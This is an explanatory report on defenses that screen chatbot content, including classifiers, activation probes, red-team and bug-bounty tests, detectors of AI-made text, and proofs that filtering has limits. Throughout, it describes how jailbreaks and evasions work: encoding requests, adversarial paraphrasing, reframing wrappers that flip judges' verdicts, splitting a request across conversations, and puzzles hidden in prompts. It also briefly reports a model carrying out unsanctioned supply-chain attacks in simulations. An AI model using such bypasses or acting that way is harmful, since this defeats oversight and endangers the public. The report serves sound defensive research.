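An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers. It can stop a request early, but it has to predict what the model would say. An output classifier checks the answer itself. Chat services display answers as the model writes them, so the classifier has to score each answer before it is complete. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, from the AI company Anthropic, the output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the service cuts the answer off as soon as a score crosses the threshold.

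Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, judging by the part written so far. Let z_t be the raw score after token t, and let σ be the function that turns it into a probability. The training algorithm can compare the correct label with σ(z_t) at every token, or with the highest probability so far,

m_t = max σ(z_s), taken over every s ≤ t.

Like the score of the monotone detector that reads execution logs, the maximum can't fall as more text arrives. This suits the service, which can't undo a decision to stop. But using the maximum can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects it. Anthropic's researchers therefore began with σ(z_t) and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three quarters of training.

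An exchange classifier reads an answer together with the message that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to the 2025 work, introduced exchange classifiers because some answers look harmless on their own and can be recognized as harmful instructions only when read with the question.

These classifiers are all separate language models, which makes them costly to run. A probe is much smaller. It reads the activations, the numbers that the chatbot's own network computes as it writes, and applies a linear formula to them:

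p_t = σ(w·ψ_t + b),

where ψ_t lists the activations at token t. For a chatbot with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

Probes are harder to train than the formula suggests, because each training label describes a whole exchange. Two answers might share a harmless opening paragraph before one of them turns to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph. Anthropic's researchers instead averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄_t, and weighted the error at each token by

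w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ),

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the shared opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight. Averaging also prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

### Training data from written rules

Training a safety classifier requires many examples of harmful exchanges, including disguised ones. Anthropic's researchers generated their examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Their constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

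A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category and answered them, and another model removed any refusals. To vary the examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased them, applied known jailbreak styles, and had a model invent more attacks. They also included a large pool of harmless material so the classifiers would learn what to let through.

This is a form of adversarial training, so it gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. But at a fixed false positive rate, the classifiers generally caught more attacks when the researchers used a larger model, more training data or more kinds of alteration.

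The operator can also change what the classifier blocks by rewriting the rules and generating new data. Anthropic did this in 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which it had released with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that writing more detailed rules about benign uses and then retraining the classifier cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no detection rate, so whether the new classifier misses more of them than the old one is unknown.

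### The first public test

The 2025 work concentrated on universal jailbreaks, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. The reasoning is that a novice who wants to build a weapon has to complete many steps. If a jailbreak gives a full answer for each step with a probability of 60%, and the steps are independent, the chance of full answers to all ten steps of a process is

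0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The researchers offer this kind of model only as an illustration. A real attacker could retry a failed step or look for the missing answer elsewhere.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. The researchers estimated that 183 took an active part. Participants knew how the system was built. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, they had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

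None of the 113 reports had answers that counted for all ten questions, though nine had them for more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report covered more than five questions, and no one covered more than six even across several reports.

The prototype was far too strict for real use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The test therefore shows that a very cautious classifier can resist a large group of motivated attackers for thousands of hours, but not that one with an acceptable false positive rate can. The grading was also flawed, because many of the highest-scoring answers earned points for length or general technical knowledge, and the researchers considered them much less useful than their scores implied.

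One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming mistake that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A system can therefore release content that its classifier has correctly flagged.

The researchers replayed a tenth of the attackers' prompts against several versions of the system to separate the classifiers' effect from that of the model's safety training. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary safety-trained model. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

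The researchers then trained smaller, less strict classifiers to block chemical-weapons content and tested them automatically. This time the attacks included styles left out of training, and the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. The safety-trained model blocked 14% of the attacks on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the compute needed to answer by 23.7%. The small rise in refusals reported earlier is an average over all traffic. False positives rose more on chemistry questions, so that average understates the effect on chemists and students.

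### A cheaper successor

In further testing, four jailbreaks got past the paired input and output classifiers and drew answers that counted as successes on every target question, after an average of 27 hours of work each. Some attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past a classifier this way may receive worse instructions, but the difference between the two figures suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

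*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the older pair with three newer designs. The first replaces the pair with one exchange classifier. The next is a cascade, in which a small exchange classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which passes on about 5.5%. For those exchanges, it combines the two raw scores:

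z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Combining the probe with the separate classifier works better than using either alone because the two make somewhat different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe alone almost matched the classifier, and the combination clearly beat both. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the same exchanges they tested on, so the measured gain may be slightly too high.

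The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that produced qualifying answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
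| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older pair and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The production system's rate is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

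Together, the three newer systems had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older pair's rate. This is better evidence of progress, although the tests used different protected models, and some also used different questions and rewards.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak, but the results for the cascade are a reason for caution. Although no participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got every question answered as fully as an unprotected model would, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme for volunteers can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped experts find.

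A cascade also depends heavily on its first stage. If the probe's score for an exchange stays below a set threshold, the exchange never reaches the larger classifier. The operator can set that threshold low, since a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing, but each reduction sends more traffic to the larger classifier.

### Classifiers in models released in 2026

Anthropic uses the same two-stage design in newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic for anything related to cyberattacks. A trained language model then examines what the probe flags, and the two scores together determine whether it is blocked. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. OpenAI's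 GPT-6 Astra also has classifiers for cyberattacks, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off for the simulations in its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) to see what the model would attempt without them.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the user usually gets an answer from an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A false positive then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the operator can set a stricter threshold. Falling back to the older model also limits what the user can gain. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

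For many security questions, the text alone doesn't determine the correct label, because a company testing its own network asks much the same things as an attacker. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from clearly prohibited ones, such as writing ransomware, to benign ones, such as fixing a known flaw. The groups in between cover tasks that serve both attackers and defenders. The classifiers block the riskier of these tasks for all ordinary users, because they can't verify who is asking or what permission that person has.

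The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". With this margin, a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly will unlock something harmless, while dangerous requests remain blocked. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An episode in June 2026 tested this reasoning. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. The US government then placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for more than two weeks. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and argued that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless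 requests during routine programming.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about others. By September, Anthropic had reduced the false positives again. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive programming work than Fable 5, though still more than Claude Opus 5.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic hired outside companies to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards before release. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. Its testers found no universal jailbreak. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan got useful information for two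 of 200 harmful or ambiguous questions.

These are good results, but 74 hours is short compared with the thousands of hours in the reward programmes. Anthropic also published the results itself and used its own review to interpret the 11 possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models from different companies under identical conditions in July and estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of a hundred. An attacker who can choose among models will use the least protected one that is capable enough, so strong classifiers at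 one company only partly protect the public.

The AI Security Institute, which has the longest public record of such tests, found that for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time required rose from minutes to several hours, and that every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

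The protection covers only the subjects a company has worked on. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red team, which attacks models to test them, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The team attributed the improvement in resistance to developers' effort and investment, not to the models becoming more capable.

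More recent tests don't suggest that the problem is solved. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI shares its findings with the companies so they can fix the weaknesses, which means the tested systems may have changed soon afterwards.

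### Detecting AI-made text and images

Some provenance detectors measure how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Someone disguising AI text has to keep its meaning but can change any of the words, and rewording can remove the difference these detectors rely on.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between AI text and human text. To find TV, take any set of texts and compare the probability that an AI's text falls in the set with the probability that a person's does. TV is the largest difference that any set can give. The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so

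detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

If rewording brings TV down to 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of the AI texts. Averaging the same limit over all false positive rates gives the formula that Sadasivan and colleagues published,

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

which allows an AUC of at most 59.5% in this example. The formula doesn't say how large TV is in practice. It is usually larger for long texts, which contain more evidence, so a detector may do well on an essay and badly on a short comment.

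Early detectors of AI-generated text were vulnerable to paraphrasing. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model to paraphrase whole passages. At a false positive rate of 1%, paraphrasing cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a well-known detector at the time, from 70.3% to 4.6%. They proposed that AI companies record everything their models write and search those records for passages with a similar meaning. In their tests, this search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at the same false positive rate, but it works only for text from companies that keep such records.

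Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) published *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million AI-written texts with 11 kinds of alteration. They set detectors to a 5% false positive rate and found that simple alterations and text from unfamiliar models fooled many of them. Different detectors failed on different alterations, so a detector's average score across alterations can hide a serious weakness to one of them.

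Plain paraphrasing has since become a poor test of detectors, because one that withstands it may still fail against someone trying to evade detection. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues found that plain paraphrasing raised the detection rates of two later detectors, RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT, at a false positive rate of 1%, probably because the language model that did the paraphrasing left its own traces. Paraphrasing directed against detectors cut the detection rate by 64% for RADAR and 99% for Fast-DetectGPT, and by an average of 88% across a range of detectors.

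Everyday processing can similarly undermine image detectors. Many rely on faint pixel patterns left by the image generator, which can be erased when websites routinely compress and resize pictures. Some detectors are also biased by their training data. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that a popular training set contained compressed real photographs and uncompressed generated images, so detectors learned partly to recognise compression.

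*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024. The AUC of openly available image detectors was 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks, and audio and video detectors fell by about as much. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic analysts. These figures combine the effects of editing, compression and newer image generators, so they don't isolate the effect of editing. AUC also doesn't measure how many fakes a detector would catch at a false positive rate of 1%, which matters more to a newspaper or a court.

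### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

The two experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers* show how much a success rate depends on the choice of attacks. Attacks on safety-trained models without classifiers succeeded 14% of the time in one experiment and 86% in the other. In the first, the prompts came from people who had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers, so the model gave few harmful answers even without them. In the second, the researchers had removed every prompt that failed on a model without safety training.

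Studies also count different things. Some report successes per prompt and others report them per attacker, per hour or per dollar. If each prompt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 200 prompts succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Attacks on the same classifier can have a success rate of 0.5% or 63%, depending on whether the rate is measured per attempt or over a series of attempts. Nobody can reliably convert one rate into the other, because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from each failure, and some approaches never work.

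The definition of success varies just as much, from one useful answer, to half the detail on more than five of eight questions, to full detail on all of them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find.

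On this scale, the same behaviour can score differently at different times. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in 2021, before anyone else knew of it, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. The scale is still a draft, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

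Finally, a success rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. The 2025 prototype refused 44% of traffic and the 2026 production system refused 0.05%, so their results against attackers reflect very different trade-offs. For provenance detectors, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% means wrongly accusing 50 of every 1,000 human writers instead of 10, and it makes the same detector appear to catch more AI text. FAR.AI avoided some of these problems in its ranking by attacking all four models under the same conditions, but its cost estimates still depend on which attacks its researchers tried.

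## Which results from malware detection carry over to screening AI content?

The mathematics of evasion applies to AI content as well as to malware, because a text classifier also computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Guarantees against evasion are harder to transfer, since they depend on what attackers can't change, and someone writing to a chatbot can change almost anything about a request while still asking for the same thing.

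The good-word attack that Lowd and Meek tried on spam filters still works. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests a linear detector for AI agents that read email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email for the agent to follow. Repeating the words with the most negative weights lowered the detection rate, but the attacker had to know those weights. Adding random text from harmless emails didn't lower it. The added words leave the hidden instructions in place, just as adding unused code to malware leaves the malware intact.

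### How the constraints compare

| | Malware | Requests to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Mostly additions, because deletions can break the program | Additions, deletions, rewording, translation, codes |
| Preserved function | The program must still run and do its damage | The model must understand the request and give a useful answer |
| Plausibility | Rarely matters, because victims don't read the code | Rarely matters, because people read few of the requests |
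| Preprocessing | The operator can remove code that never runs | The operator can paraphrase a request or erase parts of it, but may change what it means |
| Queries | The attacker may have a private copy of the detector | The attacker usually has to query the company's servers |

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) makes the point about plausibility, noting that some successful attacks add strings that any reader would notice and that can be longer than the request itself. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares the two fields directly, citing malware detection as an example of how hard it is to judge what a program does when its author wants to hide it. Most of the table's other comparisons are inferences from how the two kinds of system work.

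Defenders may have an advantage in screening AI content that they lack in malware detection. A company can notice an account that sends hundreds of blocked requests and suspend it, while a malware author with a copy of a scanner can test files unobserved.

### The jailbreak tax

A malware author edits the program that will do the damage. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot edits only the request, and the model writes the answer. The model may misunderstand a disguised request or answer it badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of usefulness. If B is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without safeguards, and J is the share of its answers that are correct after a successful jailbreak, then

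jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

J leaves out questions the model still refuses, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the jailbreak works.

Judging whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes expertise, and a fair comparison needs a version of the model without safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions on maths or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own safeguards. As a control, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects, so that they wouldn't attribute a loss of accuracy to the jailbreak if the strange wording had caused it.

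The tax, the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A jailbreak in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request had a tax of 91%, which reduced accuracy to about 8%. Others barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate didn't predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy fell by up to 26%.

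Nikolić and colleagues did not find a lower jailbreak tax in larger Llama models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found a lower tax in more capable ones. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The two results may differ because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the request into a code, which stronger models are better at reading.

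The loss was larger for questions that require reasoning than for those that mainly require recall. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the loss averaged 40%. But the strongest attack, which was automated, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the science questions by only 2%. It also got past Anthropic's classifiers on at least 23 of 25 harmful biology prompts. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model's answers less useful.

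The jailbreak tax seems to be the closest counterpart to malware that breaks when its author edits it. It helps the defender more, because a malware author can run an edited program to see whether it still works, while a novice who receives plausible but wrong instructions may have no safe way to check them. This is less of a problem for someone disguising AI-written text, who can read the final version and fix it.

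### When added context removes the harm

Adding content to ransomware leaves it just as harmful, but adding content to harmful text can make it harmless. For example, an article that warns readers about a scam might quote a message asking people to send their passwords to a certain address. The article is useful, but because it contains every word of the message, a monotone classifier that flags the message must also flag the article.

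Adding text can never lower a monotone classifier's harm score, so such a classifier would also flag many news reports, lessons and safety warnings. There is some indirect evidence that text classifiers need to recognise harmless discussion. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that adding training examples generated from rules about harmless content improved robustness by over 40%. This evidence is weak because a monotone classifier would also train on harmless examples.

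In other cases, added context leaves the harm intact, and a lower score is a mistake. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested classifiers that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. Gao put harmless sentences around harmful answers without changing the answers. For three general-purpose language models acting as judges, at least one wrapper reversed a correct "harmful" verdict in 57% to 100% of cases. A classifier trained for the task changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases. Two people reviewed 80 of the reversed verdicts and, after settling five disagreements, found that every answer still contained the harmful content.

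The percentages for two of the language models are based on only 16 and 47 answers, because those models initially missed most of the harmful answers. The trained classifier did much worse against a white-box attacker, who reversed 21 of 30 verdicts by appending 20 tokens.

One of Gao's wrappers presented the harmful text as material to help defenders recognise a threat. The same framing could be honest in a security lesson. A monotone classifier can't lower its harm score because of the framing in either case, while an accurate classifier's score has to depend on whether the framing changes what a reader can do with the passage.

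*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) applies monotonicity inside a language model. The constrained model's summaries scored slightly lower than an ordinary model's on a measure of overlap with reference summaries (24.2 compared with 25.0), and the paper reports better robustness to attacks. However, the constrained parts are monotone in numbers that the model computes internally. An added word can raise or lower those numbers, so the constraint gives no guarantee against added text.

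### When attackers can rewrite text both ways

Someone who can reword sentence A as sentence B can usually reword B as A. A robust classifier therefore has much less freedom in how it labels inputs than it does when attackers can only add content.

Write A → B if the attacker can turn A into B. Under the definition by Gimenez and colleagues, a robust classifier that flags A must also flag B. If B → A as well, a classifier that flags B must also flag A. It therefore has to flag both or neither. For a monotone score f, the same argument gives f(A) ≤ f(B) and f(B) ≤ f(A), so

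f(A) = f(B).

When edits are reversible, monotonicity becomes invariance, so the score can depend only on the meaning that all the versions share. Gimenez and colleagues allow for reversible edits, but they write about programs, and applying their definition to text is an inference.

In *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) studied a case where invariance is achievable. Their classifiers identify who wrote a piece of source code, and the attacker disguises the author's style, for example by replacing one kind of loop with an equivalent one. Wang and colleagues convert every program to a standard form before classifying it, so all the versions an attacker can produce look the same to the classifier. Against a published attack, this improved accuracy by more than 45% over adversarial training. Training took less than 12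 hours, compared with over 20 days for adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues also worked out what invariance costs. Put all inputs that the attacker's edits connect into one group. A robust classifier has to give the whole group one label, so the best it can do is choose the most common one. Its highest possible accuracy is

Σ max P(the input is in group C and has label y),

where the maximum runs over the labels y and the sum over the groups C. If 70% of the passages in a group are harmless and 30% are harmful, the classifier gets at least 30% of that group wrong. Allowing more kinds of edit can merge groups, which may lower this limit and never raises it.

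The meaning of ordinary text has no comparable standard form. Paraphrases usually differ slightly in meaning, whereas two loops can be exactly equivalent. A long chain of small rewordings could therefore turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a classifier that gave the same answer at every step would misclassify one of them. Any guarantee for text therefore has to be limited to specified rewordings, just as Gimenez and colleagues' proof covers only listed edits.

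Carefully chosen features can give a detector some invariance, but no guarantee. In the detector for email agents, some features compare the user's request, the email and the agent's output. When the researchers replaced three telltale strings in 500 attacks, the detection rate with these features fell from 92.8% to 91.6%. The rate for a model that used only text and rules fell from 82.4% to 55.4%.

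### Taking the maximum over segments

The maximum that protects MalSets from added features has a partial counterpart for text. An operator can split a text into segments s₁, s₂ and so on, score each one separately, and use

F = max f(s_i).

Adding another segment can't lower F. The rule makes sense where one harmful passage is enough to block the whole text, although it would flag an article that quotes a scam.

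Averages don't have this protection. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and an attacker adds 9,900 harmless tokens that score −1. The average falls from 5 to −0.94, but the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is still 5.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures this effect. The researchers trained probes on short requests, including some for help with cyberattacks, and then tested the probes on very long inputs that contained a request alongside large amounts of ordinary computer code.

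| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole input | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the whole input | 87.9% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of several single-token maximums | 0% | 44.0% |

Another probe that used single-token maximums flagged 82% of the long benign inputs. A maximum is prone to false alarms because every segment provides another opportunity for one. If each segment of a harmless text has an independent probability q of causing a false alarm, the probability of at least one in k segments is

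1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 0.01% and 10,000 segments, this is 63%. Short averages reduce the problem.

The maximum also does little against rewording. The probe in the third row missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks but 42.5% of those that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

A further condition is that the added text leaves the scores of existing segments unchanged. In a left-to-right language model, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so text added at the end can't change earlier activations, but text added at the beginning or in the middle can change every score after it.

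Even text added at the end can change earlier scores if the classifier reads in both directions, or if it divides the text into a fixed number of segments and the boundaries move. A weighted average over the whole input is also vulnerable, because new tokens take weight away from the old ones. Text the model would have written later can't cause these problems if the service stops an answer as soon as its score crosses the threshold.

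Segments can also look harmless separately but be harmful together. Exchange classifiers address part of this problem, but if context can affect a segment's score, an attacker may be able to add context that lowers it.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check method guarantees detection for a limited amount of added text. It uses an ordinary filter h that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The method applies h to the full prompt and to every version made by erasing up to d tokens in a permitted pattern. It flags the prompt if h labels any of these texts harmful.

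Suppose h flags the prompt P and the attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions omits exactly α, leaving P. Since h flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α. The proof holds for any such α, however the attacker chose it.

The method therefore catches at least as large a share of attacked prompts as the filter h catches of the originals. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of the originals. A small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 harmful test prompts.

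The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the numbers of checks are as follows.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Most tokens added | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | About 1,800 |
| In any positions | 6 | About 1.3 billion |

Kumar and colleagues' own prompts were much shorter. With the small classifier, the method took 0.3 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 20 tokens, and 28 seconds for up to six tokens in any position. Faster versions check only some of the possible erasures. One caught more than 90% of prompts from a known attack with 30% of the checks, but it has no guarantee.

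Like the smoothing certificates for malware, this certificate covers only a limited number of changes. Twenty tokens is about a sentence, and attackers can add pages of text. The certificate also gives no protection if the classifier h misses the original prompt or if the attacker rewords it.

Raising d eventually brings back the problem of the quoted scam. With no limit on erasures, the method would flag any text that could be turned into a flagged one by deleting words. It would be monotone under insertions, but it would also flag warnings that quote harmful passages. At d = 20, with erasures only from the end, the method correctly passed about 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the small classifier. A false positive rate of 2% or 3% is still far too high for a large chat service.

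### Why rare harm makes false alarms expensive

Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. A million exchanges then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% wrongly flags about 10,000 of them. If it also catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

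πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Malware researchers often test on data with a far larger share of malicious inputs than in the chatbot example. A tenth of the apps in Pierazzi and colleagues' collection were malicious. At that share, a false positive rate of 1% produces nine false alarms for every 100 malicious apps, compared with about 10,000 for every 100 harmful exchanges in the chatbot example.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but developers do weigh false alarms heavily. When choosing thresholds for the Gemini probes, the researchers weighted the error rate on ordinary benign requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. Even if 100 of those million were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of its 500 alarms would be false.

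Monotonicity therefore probably reduces accuracy more for chatbot classifiers than for malware detectors. It lowered the detection rate of Incer and colleagues' malware detector by 13 percentage points at a false positive rate of about 1%. A chat service needs a much lower false positive rate, and a monotone classifier would have to reach it without using many of the signs that a request is harmless.

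### Theoretical limits on filtering

Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for filters that inspect only a model's output. They assume the model can apply any reversible rewriting g that a user requests, and that the user can undo it. A harmful text x and its rewritten form g(x) then give the user the same information, so a filter that classifies text by meaning must block both.

Suppose the filter permits one text and blocks another. Some reversible rewriting turns the blocked text into the permitted one, so the permitted text might be an encoded version of the blocked one. A filter that doesn't know which rewriting the user is using must therefore block both. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. This is the earlier invariance argument with no limit on the rewriting.

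The theorem's assumptions are strong. Real models make mistakes when they follow complicated rewriting instructions, and an operator may reasonably permit a text even though some code could give it a harmful meaning. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually can't design a code around a particular permitted text and would have to use a general method such as encryption. The theorem also doesn't cover exchange classifiers, which read the input together with the output, or probes, which read the model's internal activations.

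Two other arguments from Glukhov and colleagues still apply to exchange classifiers. The first is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave harmfully. This result assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have, but malware detection shows that the problem is also hard in practice.

A user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A classifier that sees one conversation at a time may have nothing to detect. Malware authors do something similar when they write a harmless-looking program that downloads the malicious part later. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, which limits how much a novice can gain.

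Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove that some models have no effective input filter. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle is to compute

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut. Everyone else is believed to need about t squarings, one after another.

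In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the puzzle's answer, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it, but a much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. The model has to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, which Ball and colleagues concede is contrived behaviour. They respond that cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. The theorem also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and can't see the model's internals. A related theorem covers output filters, including those that run longer than the model, but the harm then depends on a hidden message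 that the filter can't decode in time.

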